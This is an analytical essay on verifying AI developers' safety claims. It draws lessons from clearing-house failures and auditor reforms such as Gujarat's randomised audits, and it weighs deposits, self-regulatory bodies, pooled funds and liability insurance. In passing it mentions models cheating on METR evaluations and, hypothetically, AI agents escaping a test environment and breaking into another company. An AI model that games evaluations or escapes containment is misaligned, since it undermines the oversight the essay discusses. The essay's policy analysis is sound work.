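On the morning of 15 September 2008, the London clearing house LCH.Clearnet declared two companies of the American bank Lehman Brothers in default. Within 25 minutes, traders on loan from member banks had begun to hedge Lehman's interest rate swaps, according to de Terán (2008) in *Financial News*. Lehman had 66,390 of these swaps, in five currencies, with a total notional value of $9 trillion. In an interest rate swap, two parties exchange interest payments on a notional sum that never changes hands, so far less than $9 trillion was at risk. By 3 October the clearing house had auctioned all the swaps to other members. Its press release, *$9 trillion Lehman OTC interest rate swap default successfully resolved* (2008), presents this as a success for an industry-led solution, and the outcome supports that claim. *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years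 apart* (2018), from the Bank for International Settlements, puts the cost at about a third of the margin that Lehman had posted, so neither the clearing house nor its members lost anything.

Preparation helped a great deal. Banks that joined the swap service had to promise to lend staff in a default and to take over a failed member's contracts, and they had rehearsed doing so.

The clearing house knew what Lehman owed, but it had much more trouble finding out whose trades it was holding. In markets other than swaps, Lehman had mixed some clients' positions with its own, and the clearing house needed Lehman's records to separate them. Its staff could not get into the bank's offices at first, and they had not known how Lehman kept its books. The records they eventually received were reams of coded printouts. De Terán reports that they lost about 36 hours to the problem.

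Ten years later, a single trader caused a clearing house more trouble. Einar Aas had bet through Nasdaq Clearing, in Sweden, that Nordic and German electricity prices would converge. On 10 September 2018 the gap between them widened 17 times more than average, according to FIA, the futures industry's trade association. Aas could not pay his margin in full. The clearing house auctioned his position among four other members and lost €114 million more than his collateral covered. Nasdaq paid the first €7 million, and the members' default fund paid the other €107 million.

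Lehman's portfolio was huge, but it was fairly balanced and part of an even larger market. Aas held a large share of a small and shrinking market. Nasdaq had nevertheless asked for no extra margin to cover that concentration, and had given him a 50 per cent discount because it assumed the two prices would keep moving together. BIS says some observers have suggested that clearing houses sometimes set margins low to compete for business.

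The timing was also partly lucky. Reuters' *High stakes* (2018) reports that the default fund held only €74 million in March, and that Nasdaq raised it to €133 million in June and €166 million on 1 September, nine days before the crash. The March fund would not have covered the loss, though according to BIS it had further reserves behind it. Reuters' *Nasdaq Clearing fined $36 million in Sweden over 2018 trader default* reports that the surviving members had two business days to refill the fund or face default themselves. Sweden's regulator imposed the $36 million fine for deficiencies in the clearing house's operations.

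### Three clearing houses that failed

BIS's *CCP failures* (2018) counts only three clearing house failures in the previous 50 years. The best documented is that of the Paris commodities clearing house, which *The Failure of a Clearinghouse* (Bignon and Vuillemey, 2017) reconstructs from archives. Sugar prices had risen sixfold in a year, and many small investors had entered the market through a broker called Nataf. Nataf's share of all open positions grew from 9 per cent in January 1974 to 56 per cent, held for about 600 clients, when it defaulted that December. The clearing house's rules let it charge risky brokers a higher margin, but it always charged every broker the same margin per ton.

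Prices began to fall on 21 November, and Nataf's account was in deficit by the 25th. The clearing house broke its own rules by continuing to register Nataf's trades, and declared the default only on 2 December, when Nataf's margin was gone. It then supported closing the market. Under one of its rules, a closure in exceptional circumstances meant settling contracts at the average price of the previous 20 trading days, which was about 20 per cent above the latest price. At the average price, Nataf would have been solvent and the clearing house would have lost nothing.

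Sugar dealers offered to take over Nataf's contracts at the latest price. Accepting would have cost the clearing house about a quarter of its capital. It refused and waited for the courts. In June 1975 France's highest administrative court ruled that the closure had been unlawful. By then sugar was far cheaper and the clearing house could not cover its losses. The large shareholders sold their shares for one franc each, and traders who had correctly bet on a fall gave up much of their profit. Associations of sugar and beet producers, who needed the market, put in 15 million francs.

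Bignon and Vuillemey blame limited liability for these decisions. Suppose, using invented figures, that a clearing house with capital of 32 can close a failing member's position today at a loss of 20. If it waits, the loss is equally likely to disappear because the price recovers or to grow to 60. Waiting raises the expected loss from 20 to 30. But the owners cannot lose more than 32, so their own expected loss falls from 20 to 16, and other people bear the rest. The Paris clearing house was also run largely by brokers whose clients had bet on rising prices, and its president's former firm had made the same bet.

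The Kuala Lumpur clearing house failed because of palm oil trading. One trader, Loo Cheng Ghee, had sold large amounts that he could not deliver, and when the clearing house asked his broker to restrict him, he spread his trading among five others. All six brokers defaulted. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Examining the Causes of Historical Failures of Central Counterparties* (2021) dates the failure to March 1984, while BIS and Bignon and Vuillemey give 1983. There had been warnings about Loo, but some board members reportedly held palm oil positions and felt unable to act. The regulator had no power to intervene. When trading resumed a week later, the price had fallen by more than half, and a year later trading volume was down by over 95 per cent.

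In Hong Kong, one trader and a few associates held more than half of all the bets on a rising share index. Traders had to deposit a margin of about 8 per cent of a contract's value, and on 19 October 1987 the index fell by 11 per cent. Traders failed to pay nearly 30 per cent of the margin then due, and the shortfall was more than the company that guaranteed the trades held. The exchange closed for the rest of the week. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, the government, the guarantor's shareholders and the brokers agreed on a rescue of HK$2 billion. The BIS reports HK$1 billion, all from the government. The money let the market reopen, and Cox, in *Central counterparties in crisis*, calls this the only known successful rescue of its kind.

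In all three cities, the clearing house had let one trader or broker grow so large that their failure would endanger it. The public authorities were also weak. The Reserve Bank of Australia thinks that modern rules on margin, default funds and supervision have largely dealt with these problems, but Nasdaq's loss in 2018 came after most of those rules were in place.

### What a clearing house does not check

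*Trust at Machine Speed* (Chiu, 2025) calls for a clearing house for AI agents that do business with each other. It concludes that the clearing house where London bankers began to exchange cheques in the 1770s "made honesty verifiable". This claims too much, because a clearing house checks whether the money arrived on time rather than whether traders are honest. LCH.Clearnet cleared Lehman's trades for years without knowing how the bank had mixed up its clients' positions, and did not need to know until the bank failed. Clearing does not do much for openness either. The economist Darrell Duffie told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2009) that most information about credit default swaps stays confidential even after clearing.

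Chiu's comparison fits trading agents better than it would fit developers making safety claims, because an order, such as 500 units at $12 each, has a price and a delivery date. But in the essay's main example, two agents agree on an order while meaning slightly different products. A clearing house would miss this because both sides would pay on time.

Safety claims lack most of what makes clearing possible. A clearing house needs standard contracts so that it can value thousands of them together. Most of the credit default swaps that ruined the insurer AIG in 2008 were not standard, and Duffie thought no clearing house would have accepted them. Safety claims are much less uniform than those swaps. METR's results for a single model ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating.

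A clearing house also needs a market price for the contracts it clears. Prices let the Paris clearing house see within four days that Nataf was in trouble, though it chose not to act. No market sets a daily price on the claim that a model refuses dangerous requests, and a hidden training run might go unnoticed for months.

Collateral is even harder to copy. The sweet maker's $50,000 was enough because the price of sugar moves by a limited amount in two days, and any loss is a sum of money. Nobody knows how much harm a dangerous model might do, and money would not make up for some of it. A clearing house can also repair a default by finding someone else to take over the contract, but once a developer has released a model it promised to hold back, no other company can keep that promise for it.

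Netting has no equivalent at all. Debts in opposite directions cancel, but if two developers both cut corners, the dangers add up.

A body for leading AI developers would also have very few members, perhaps a dozen, and one of them could dominate it from the first day. The Paris clearing house got into trouble when one of its 35 brokers came to hold more than half the business.

### A pledge backed by deposits

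Developers could still copy the deposit. Suppose two rivals each pledge not to start a training run above a certain size before 1 July. Each deposits money with an outside body, which keeps it if inspectors find that that developer broke the pledge.

G is what a developer would gain by secretly breaking the pledge, and D is the deposit. The detection rate p is the chance that inspectors detect a real breach. The false-alarm rate q is the chance that they report a breach when there is none, perhaps because they mistake an inefficient training run for a hidden one.

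A developer that keeps the pledge can expect to lose qD. One that breaks it gains G and can expect to lose pD. Keeping the pledge therefore pays if −qD ≥ G − pD, which is the same as

(p − q)D ≥ G

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer would gain $2 billion by cheating (G), and that the chance of losing the deposit is 25 per cent for a cheat (p) and 5 per cent for an honest developer (q). The deposit must then be at least $2 billion ÷ (0.25 − 0.05) = $10 billion to deter cheating. An honest developer's expected loss is 5 per cent of that, or $0.5 billion. If p and q were equal, no deposit would be big enough, because cheating would not make a developer more likely to lose it.

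More inspections do not necessarily make this cheaper. The table compares one inspection with three, assuming that each has the same error rates and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for finding a breach | p | q | Deposit needed | Expected cost to an honest developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 25% | 5% | $10 billion | $500 million |
| Three checks, any one is enough | 57.8% | 14.3% | $4.6 billion | $655 million |
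| Three checks, at least two must agree | 15.6% | 0.7% | $13.4 billion | $97 million |

Requiring two positive findings instead of one before a developer forfeits its deposit makes honest developers much less likely to lose theirs, but it also lets more cheats escape, so the deposit has to be larger. A developer with plenty of cash would probably prefer this stricter standard of proof. Better technical detection would help under either standard by raising p without raising q.

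An honest developer must also want to join, which it will only if the rival's restraint is worth more to it than the risk of a false alarm plus the cost of tying up the money. If the developer pays 8 per cent a year for capital and the deposit earns 4 per cent, a $10 billion deposit costs another $400 million a year. Small developers could not raise that much, so their deposits would have to be based on what they could gain by cheating, which is presumably less.

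G is the hardest number to know, because only the developer knows what it would gain by cheating, and it has an interest in naming a low figure. G can also change fast. If a company thought it was close to a breakthrough worth $50 billion, the deposit in the first example would have to be $250 billion. The Paris clearing house changed its initial margin 12 times in about a year to keep up with the price of sugar, but developers would have no such price to follow. A company close to bankruptcy might risk cheating however large the deposit, since it would have little left to lose.

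The clearing houses' failures suggest some rules for whoever holds the money. Members should not decide whether another member has broken the pledge, given what happened in Paris and Kuala Lumpur. The holder should also have to act by a fixed date, so that it cannot wait in the hope that the problem goes away. A forfeited deposit should not go to the rival or the inspectors, because the rival would then profit from false accusations and the inspectors from finding breaches.

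Two developers could keep a pledge to limit training runs without making anyone safer if the limit were too high, as can happen with a treaty between states.

### Rivals testing each other

OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to checking each other in 2025, though neither put down a deposit. In early summer each ran its in-house tests on the other's publicly released models, and in August both published their results. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse.

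Rivals have some advantages as verifiers. They know how these models work, and a developer can't easily prepare its model for tests that a competitor wrote in private. A finding that favours the tester's rival, like Anthropic's on o3, is also more believable than praise from a paid consultant. But the exercise covered only models already on sale, so it could not show what either company was running internally. And two companies that expect to test each other again have a reason to be polite, as do nuclear operators who inspect each other's plants.

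Thomas, a law student at Harvard, wants something much stronger. His model is FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Every brokerage firm must join, and FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a $1.3 billion budget funded by industry fees. It writes the rules and can fine members or bar them from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves the rules and hears appeals.

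Under his plan, Congress would create a new agency and require every AI company above a certain size to join a self-regulatory body. The Frontier Model Forum, which most leading developers already belong to, would become that body. Each member would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors approved by the agency. The board's rules could include minimum testing periods, a minimum share of revenue for safety, and outside audits. If a model scored above a limit on a test of biological risk, for instance, its developer would have to complete further tests before release. If the developer released it without them, the body could suspend the model and impose fines.

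Suspension would serve the same purpose as a deposit without tying up any money. If a model earned $500 million a week (another invented figure), a 20-week suspension would cost its owner $10 billion.

### Safety rules and cartels

The legal objection is that competitors may not agree among themselves to hold back their products. To a customer, a pact among AI companies to delay their models looks much like a pact among airlines to run fewer flights. Thomas replies that Congress can settle this by statute, as it did for stockbrokers. FINRA can coordinate rival firms without breaking antitrust law because a statute authorizes it and a public agency supervises it. This seems right, but it means that developers who set up a deposit scheme by themselves would be taking a legal risk.

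Such coordination can still do harm even when a statute makes it legal. A minimum testing period protects the public, but it also relieves every member of the pressure to be first. If members set the period at six months when two would be enough, customers wait four extra months with no added safety, and outsiders would struggle to prove that two months was enough.

One of Thomas's own examples supports this worry. In the "odd-eighths" scandal of 1994, Nasdaq dealers turned out to have avoided prices that ended in an odd eighth of a dollar, which kept their profit on each trade high. They belonged to a self-regulatory body supervised by the SEC. Thomas concludes that boards need more outsiders, which the SEC then required. But researchers found the pattern in published prices, and a discussion about how long a safety test should take would leave no such record.

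Critics also fear that established companies would write rules to keep newcomers out. Thomas thinks this is less of a danger in AI than among small stockbrokers, because compliance costs little compared with the billions of dollars already spent on a leading model. Newcomers could also object during public consultation. His answer is weaker on the content of the rules, since a test might happen to suit the way existing members build their models. Under his plan, the body could update its tests immediately and the agency would review the changes afterwards, so a newcomer might miss a launch before anyone heard its complaint.

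He accepts that a dozen powerful members would be harder to control than thousands of small ones, and wants strong independent directors and protection for whistleblowers. He also points out that an agency can watch a dozen companies closely, whereas Bernie Madoff could hide his fraud among thousands of brokers. Both points are fair, but a small group can also collude more easily.

The body might also hesitate to use its powers. If most of its fees and expertise came from two or three companies, it would be about as reluctant to suspend one company's flagship product as the Paris clearing house was to declare Nataf in default. Thomas suggests that the agency could have power to go to court if the body failed to act. Judging by the clearing houses, this seems to be the most important part of his plan.

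It would still be an American law, so developers in China would not have to join. A member that delayed a model to finish its tests could be bound by a promise that some of its competitors had never made.

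## Who pays, chooses and inspects the verifier

A self-regulatory body funded by its members' fees may hesitate to punish them, and a verifier funded by a developer's fees is in much the same position. Yet companies usually hire their own inspectors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every market they knew of, the audited party directly hires the auditor. AI developers also choose their evaluators, even when they don't pay them.

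### How a client's money can bend a report

The simplest pressure on a verifier is the hope of repeat business. Suppose a verifier earns $200,000 a year in profit from a developer and expects to keep the contract for ten years. If an unfavourable report would end the contract, writing one would cost the verifier $2 million. A falsely favourable report costs nothing unless somebody exposes it. If the chance of exposure is 2 per cent, a verifier who cares only about money will write the false report unless exposure would cost more than $100 million ($2 million ÷ 0.02).

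Verifiers who also sell advice to the client have more to lose by displeasing it. The client can quietly punish them by cancelling the advisory work, whereas dismissing an auditor attracts attention.

A developer can also shop for a lenient verifier, even if every verifier is honest. Suppose verifiers use different methods, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of approving a certain weak safeguard. If the developer sounds out ten of them, the chance that at least one would approve it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. The developer can then hire that verifier.

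Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill found signs of such pressures in supply chains, where Western brands use private auditors to check factories for problems such as child labour and unsafe buildings. In the nearly 17,000 audits they analysed in a 2016 paper, auditors reported fewer violations when the factory, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when the same person had audited the factory before, and when the team had less training or experience. Payers were not assigned at random, so the factories that paid may have been better run, but an experiment in India removed that doubt.

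### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required many of its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant hired a private firm, which measured its air and water pollution on three visits and reported to the plant and to the state's Pollution Control Board. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off firms that filed false reports.

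Industrial plants in India paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a full audit cost about 40,000, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. So many auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

In 2009 the board and the researchers began to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

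- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges that never audited plants of this class repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

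Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. For particulates such as soot, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit, but 59 per cent did. They placed nearly three-quarters of plants just below the limit, where only 19 per cent belonged. A false reading just under the limit makes sense because a very low one might draw the board's attention.

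The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm reported more pollution at plants it was assigned to than at plants that had hired it, so better auditors do not explain the drop.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28 per cent. The fall came mostly from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system accounted for much of the difference. It shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations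 if the top 1 per cent of readings are capped.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because only the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished, cleaned up. The board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when a plant was up to 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent when it was over ten times. Honest reports therefore reduced pollution where a regulator was ready to act on them. Honest reports about AI models might change little if nobody with power over the developer acts on them.

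The researchers introduced the four parts as a package, so the experiment cannot show which of them caused the effect. Testing every combination would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each, and groups that small are too imprecise to compare well. Some combinations also make little sense, since a central pool would achieve little if plants could still pick a lenient auditor, as would random assignment if the fee did not cover the cost of the measurements.

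The accuracy bonus probably helped. Reported pollution at the assigned plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the others at the start of the second year, just when the bonus began, although something else could have changed then. Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the more truthful reports. An audit firm that worked under both systems had the extra money whichever plant it was auditing, but it reported more truthfully at the plants where others had assigned it and might check its work.

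Duflo and her colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced about $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water, but they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the results might fade, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state. Software makes the assignments, so officials have no say in who audits whom. Plants still pay for their audits, but the price is fixed and they cannot choose the auditor. India's national audit rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*, although Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* finds gaps in the rules' transparency and allocation of authority.

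Gujarat's old audit system already had certification, limits on repeat audits and the threat of being struck off, safeguards that people often propose for AI verifiers. They failed because plants still chose their auditors and nobody repeated the measurements.

### Enron and the inspectors of auditors

The same conflict arose in American accounting at Enron, an energy company that collapsed in December 2001 after concealing its debts. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. According to Koivula and Tlaie (2025) in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Its staff also shredded Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but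 by then Andersen had lost its clients and was effectively out of business.

Andersen risked a worldwide business with annual revenue of about $9 billion for a client that paid it $52 million. One explanation is that the partner who manages a client benefits from keeping it, while a scandal hurts the whole firm. A verifier's reputation therefore offers less protection than it seems to, because the people who write the report may not be the ones who lose most if it proves false.

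Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act created the PCAOB, a private nonprofit corporation that decides which firms may audit listed companies, and investigates and fines those firms. The act also restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. It moved the choice of auditor from the managers to a committee of independent directors, but the company still pays the auditor. Three former chairmen of the SEC testified in favour of making companies change their audit firm regularly, but as Duflo and colleagues note, that proposal did not become law.

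The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least every three years. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff. In the worst category of deficiency, the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the accounts may still have been right. The PCAOB found such a deficiency in 46 per cent of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. For the four largest firms, the figures were 26 and 20 per cent. Inspectors look for risky audits, so the average audit is probably better.

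Some evidence that inspection helps comes from countries whose governments barred PCAOB inspections. A 2016 paper by Phillip Lamoreaux compared the auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely than those it could not to warn that a client might fail, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. The countries also differed in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than it would be if the auditors open to inspection had been chosen at random.

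An inspector of auditors also needs political support. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The proposal failed because it did not meet the Senate's rules for budget bills.

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* argues that investors trust Walmart's financial figures mainly because private auditors, most of them working for profit, check them under public oversight. It adds that a legal duty to disclose would not create this trust by itself. That seems right, so a profit motive need not disqualify an AI verifier. But the argument depends on public oversight, which AI verifiers do not yet have.

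### Who pays AI evaluators

METR is funded by donations and has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so it avoids the most direct form of the auditor's conflict of interest. It has, however, accepted free access to models and computing credits.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines who funds the 12 research organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum. In an open letter on embedded evaluators, the forum said AI companies should rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". According to Bak-Coleman, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund the evaluators, and staff move freely between all three. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that has spent heavily on preventing disasters from AI.

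One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a member organisation. Hedley earlier advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, directed an AI programme at a charity in the movement, and helped found a forecasting institute that the movement funds. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, the charity was called "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures".

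METR's conflict-of-interest policy tells staff to write down any potential conflicts in full, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman applies this test to METR and thinks the wider network of financial and career ties may fail it. He expects people to reply that some donors have moved their stakes in AI companies into charitable vehicles, and that former employees have sold their shares or changed their minds. He answers that he objects to the structure, whatever the individuals intend, and that public confidence matters as well as actual influence.

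This is a fair point about confidence, but the links he maps do not show whether a report is biased, or in which direction. An oil company's charity presumably wants good news about oil, but a donor who owns part of an AI company and also fears AI may want good news about the company and bad news about AI. METR's November criticism of Anthropic's risk report, for instance, would not reassure a sceptic who suspects METR of exaggerating the danger to please donors who worry about AI.

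Access may influence an evaluator more than donations do. If Anthropic sent METR away, METR would lose no fee, but it would lose the access that makes its reports worth reading. That gives an evaluator a reason to be tactful, much like an auditor who wants to keep a client. The prospect of a job can have the same effect. Koivula and Tlaie point out that evaluators may later work for the developers they assess, and that those who come from AI companies may still hold shares they cannot yet sell.

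METR has not always claimed the auditing role that others give it. In an older statement, reproduced in the forum post *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, and described that work as informal pilots. Its stated priority was the science of evaluation, so that others, including governments, could use its methods.

Groups that promote audits have financial ties too. Kahn reports that AVERI, the nonprofit Miles Brundage founded to campaign for independent audits of leading AI companies, has money from Coefficient Giving (a large charity that funds work on AI safety), employees of AI companies and an AI insurer. An insurer would benefit from better audits, which is much less worrying than a developer's interest, but it still has a reason to want more audits sold.

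Commercial evaluators depend on client fees, and few rules protect their independence. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN accepts that there will always be a "perception of loss of impartiality" when the client pays. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says that pure independence is "nearly impossible" because the field is so undeveloped. According to Fathom, many evaluators have commercial relationships with companies whose systems they might evaluate, and no shared rules define a conflict of interest. Fathom itself promotes a scheme of licensed private verifiers.

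Under most plans for third-party verification, developers would hire their own verifiers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this the plans' key design flaw. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticises OpenAI's proposal because developers would retain their own auditors and there would be no government-licensed body of evaluators with financial protection. AI companies are also key players in designing and marketing evaluations, according to Abdu and Jacobs's *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*. Choosing evaluators neutrally would not help much if they all used the developer's questions.

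### Three remedies

The table compares the main proposals for separating verifiers from the developers they check.

| | Pooled fund | Accreditation and inspection | Compulsory liability insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the verifier | The fund | Usually the developer, from an approved list | The insurer, but the developer chooses the insurer |
| Who pays | All developers, by a formula | Usually the developer | The insurer, out of the premiums |
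| Who would notice a lenient verifier | Nobody, unless the fund has some tests repeated | Inspectors who review or repeat its work | The insurer, once claims arrive |
| What leniency costs | Future assignments | The verifier's licence | The insurer's own money |
| Main difficulty in AI | Few organisations can do the work | Inspectors have no settled standard to apply | Some losses exceed any insurer's capital |

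Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay perhaps 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund. They estimate that a leading company would contribute $10 million to $50 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs about $1 million, so even the lower contribution would buy about ten. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select and pay the assessors, and move them to another developer after a set period.

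This is close to what worked in Gujarat, with two differences. First, more than 30 audit firms took part there each year, whereas only a few organisations can examine a leading AI model. A random draw among three evaluators would still stop a developer from choosing the friendliest, but a developer that could veto individual people, as OpenAI can with Transluce's team, would regain much of that choice. Second, a state board backed the Gujarat scheme, whereas Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the developers' own Frontier Model Forum should bring the founding companies together and provide the initial funding. If contributions stayed voluntary, a developer that disliked the reports about it could stop paying.

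Under rotation, an AI evaluator may need months to learn how a developer's systems work and would have to leave soon afterwards. Duflo and colleagues recognise this problem in financial auditing and suggest assignments longer than one year where learning about a client is expensive.

Accreditation would help buyers who cannot judge evaluators for themselves. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate", and he would build accreditation first. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends public registers of verifiers, regular competence tests, peer review, protected channels for complaints and published disciplinary decisions. It also recommends that verifiers carry insurance against their own mistakes, once insurers offer it.

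Gujarat's auditors had certificates, so a register is unlikely to be enough. It would help if an accreditation body also repeated some of an evaluator's tests. Suppose it reran 20, chosen at random, on the same fixed version of the model. If the evaluator had misreported 10 per cent of its results, the body would have about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of picking at least one misreported result. It would have to repeat each test often enough to tell a false report from ordinary variation in the model's answers.

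Inspectors cannot check a judgement, such as METR's guess that AI accounts for 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration, by rerunning an evaluation. They would have to read the evaluator's notes and assess whether the evidence supports the conclusion, as the PCAOB does with auditors' working papers. They would therefore need access to the developer's secrets, which developers are already reluctant to share with even one outsider.

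### Putting an insurer's money behind the judgement

The Institute for Law & AI proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead of hiring verifiers. An insurer who is too lenient has to pay the resulting claims, while a lenient verifier loses at most its reputation. If an insurer sells a developer $100 million of cover, the expected annual cost is $1 million if the chance of a claim for the full amount is 1 per cent a year, and $3 million if it is 3 per cent. The insurer would therefore pay a verifier well for an accurate estimate of that chance before setting the premium.

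Insurers have reduced risks in this way before. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, opens with the fire insurance company that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI, by an employee of an AI insurance company, explains that safer customers let an insurer offer lower premiums and win business, and that any further reduction in risk after the sale adds to its profit. These supporters have their own interests. Dattani helped found an AI insurance company and, according to Bak-Coleman, sits on METR's board.

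Insurance usefully changes who hires the verifier, but an insurer still needs somebody to examine the developer. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers cannot see which models their customers run, how they govern them, or whether their claimed controls exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed ways to verify customers' security. Cyber insurers put a price on the risk but did little to make customers reduce it. A commentator in Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* expects compulsory audits to let insurers write clearer cover.

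The insurer's stake also depends on the law, because the insurer pays only what a court would make the developer pay. Under current American law, according to Noema, victims have to prove that the developer left out a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. Few precautions in AI are well established, so an insurer could cover a dangerous developer at little cost unless legislators also widened liability.

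A developer can also shop for a lenient insurer. Losses soon correct this leniency when accidents are common, but may not when they are rare. If a disaster has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year, an insurer that ignores it has about a 95 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a claim, and can undercut stricter competitors throughout.

### Losses that nobody could pay

The argument for insurance is weakest for the AI disasters that worry people most. Suppose a disaster has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year and would cause $100 billion of damage, and the insurer has $2 billion of capital. Society's expected loss is $500 million a year, but the insurer's is only $10 million because it cannot lose more than it has. The insurer would have no financial reason to demand a precaution costing $50 million a year, even one that removed the danger. Limited liability gave the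 owners of the Paris clearing house a similar incentive.

Investors could put up more money in advance. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, which regulators might require as a condition of a licence. Investors would place their money in a separate legal entity and receive regular payments from the developer. They would lose the money if a defined AI catastrophe occurred. Because the money would already be set aside, nobody's bankruptcy could prevent the payout. But the bonds would cover only the sum invested, and someone would have to decide whether a disaster met the definition.

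Trout (2024) would have the government insure against AI disasters instead. Developers of models above a certain size would have to join and pay according to the risk they create. He prefers this to having the state back up private insurers, because the government could then influence developers' incentives directly. To set the price, the government would have to measure each developer's risk, so the problem of trusting whoever does the measuring remains. A government can borrow far more than an insurer, but Trout accepts that no government could pay for an existential catastrophe. Investors lending to the government would not demand extra interest for that risk either, because the money would be no use to them afterwards.

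Insurance could still reduce extreme risks where they share a cause with smaller accidents. An insurer that pays when AI agents escape from a test and break into another company will want stronger test environments, which might also stop a much worse escape. But the insurer would learn little from those claims about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

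## Laws that license or require private verifiers

A pooled fund or an insurer can take the choice of verifier away from a developer, but only a law can make a reluctant developer accept a verifier at all. A government could inspect developers itself, as many governments inspect restaurant kitchens, but the main American proposals would have it supervise private bodies that check the developers.

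### A market for regulators

The idea of licensing private regulators for AI comes largely from *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and regulation. In their proposal, the government decides what outcome it wants, licenses private regulators to achieve it, and can withdraw a licence. Companies that build or use AI must buy supervision from a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one.

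Clark and Hadfield use commercial drones as their example, because an attacker might fool the AI models that steer them. Suppose a government allows at most one injury in ten million drone flights (an invented figure). One private regulator might make its clients test their models against doctored images, while another might monitor flights live. The government would let each regulator choose its method and would check the results. If one regulator's clients kept injuring people, that regulator would lose its licence, and its clients would have to hire another.

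Private regulators could be for-profit companies or nonprofits. Clark and Hadfield expect them to attract money and talent that public agencies cannot. In 2017 the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total, while Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development. Private regulators could also work in several countries, as AI companies do.

This differs from self-regulation because elected governments, not the industry, decide what counts as safe enough. Under the plan to turn the Frontier Model Forum into a self-regulatory body, AI companies would sit on the board that writes the rules.

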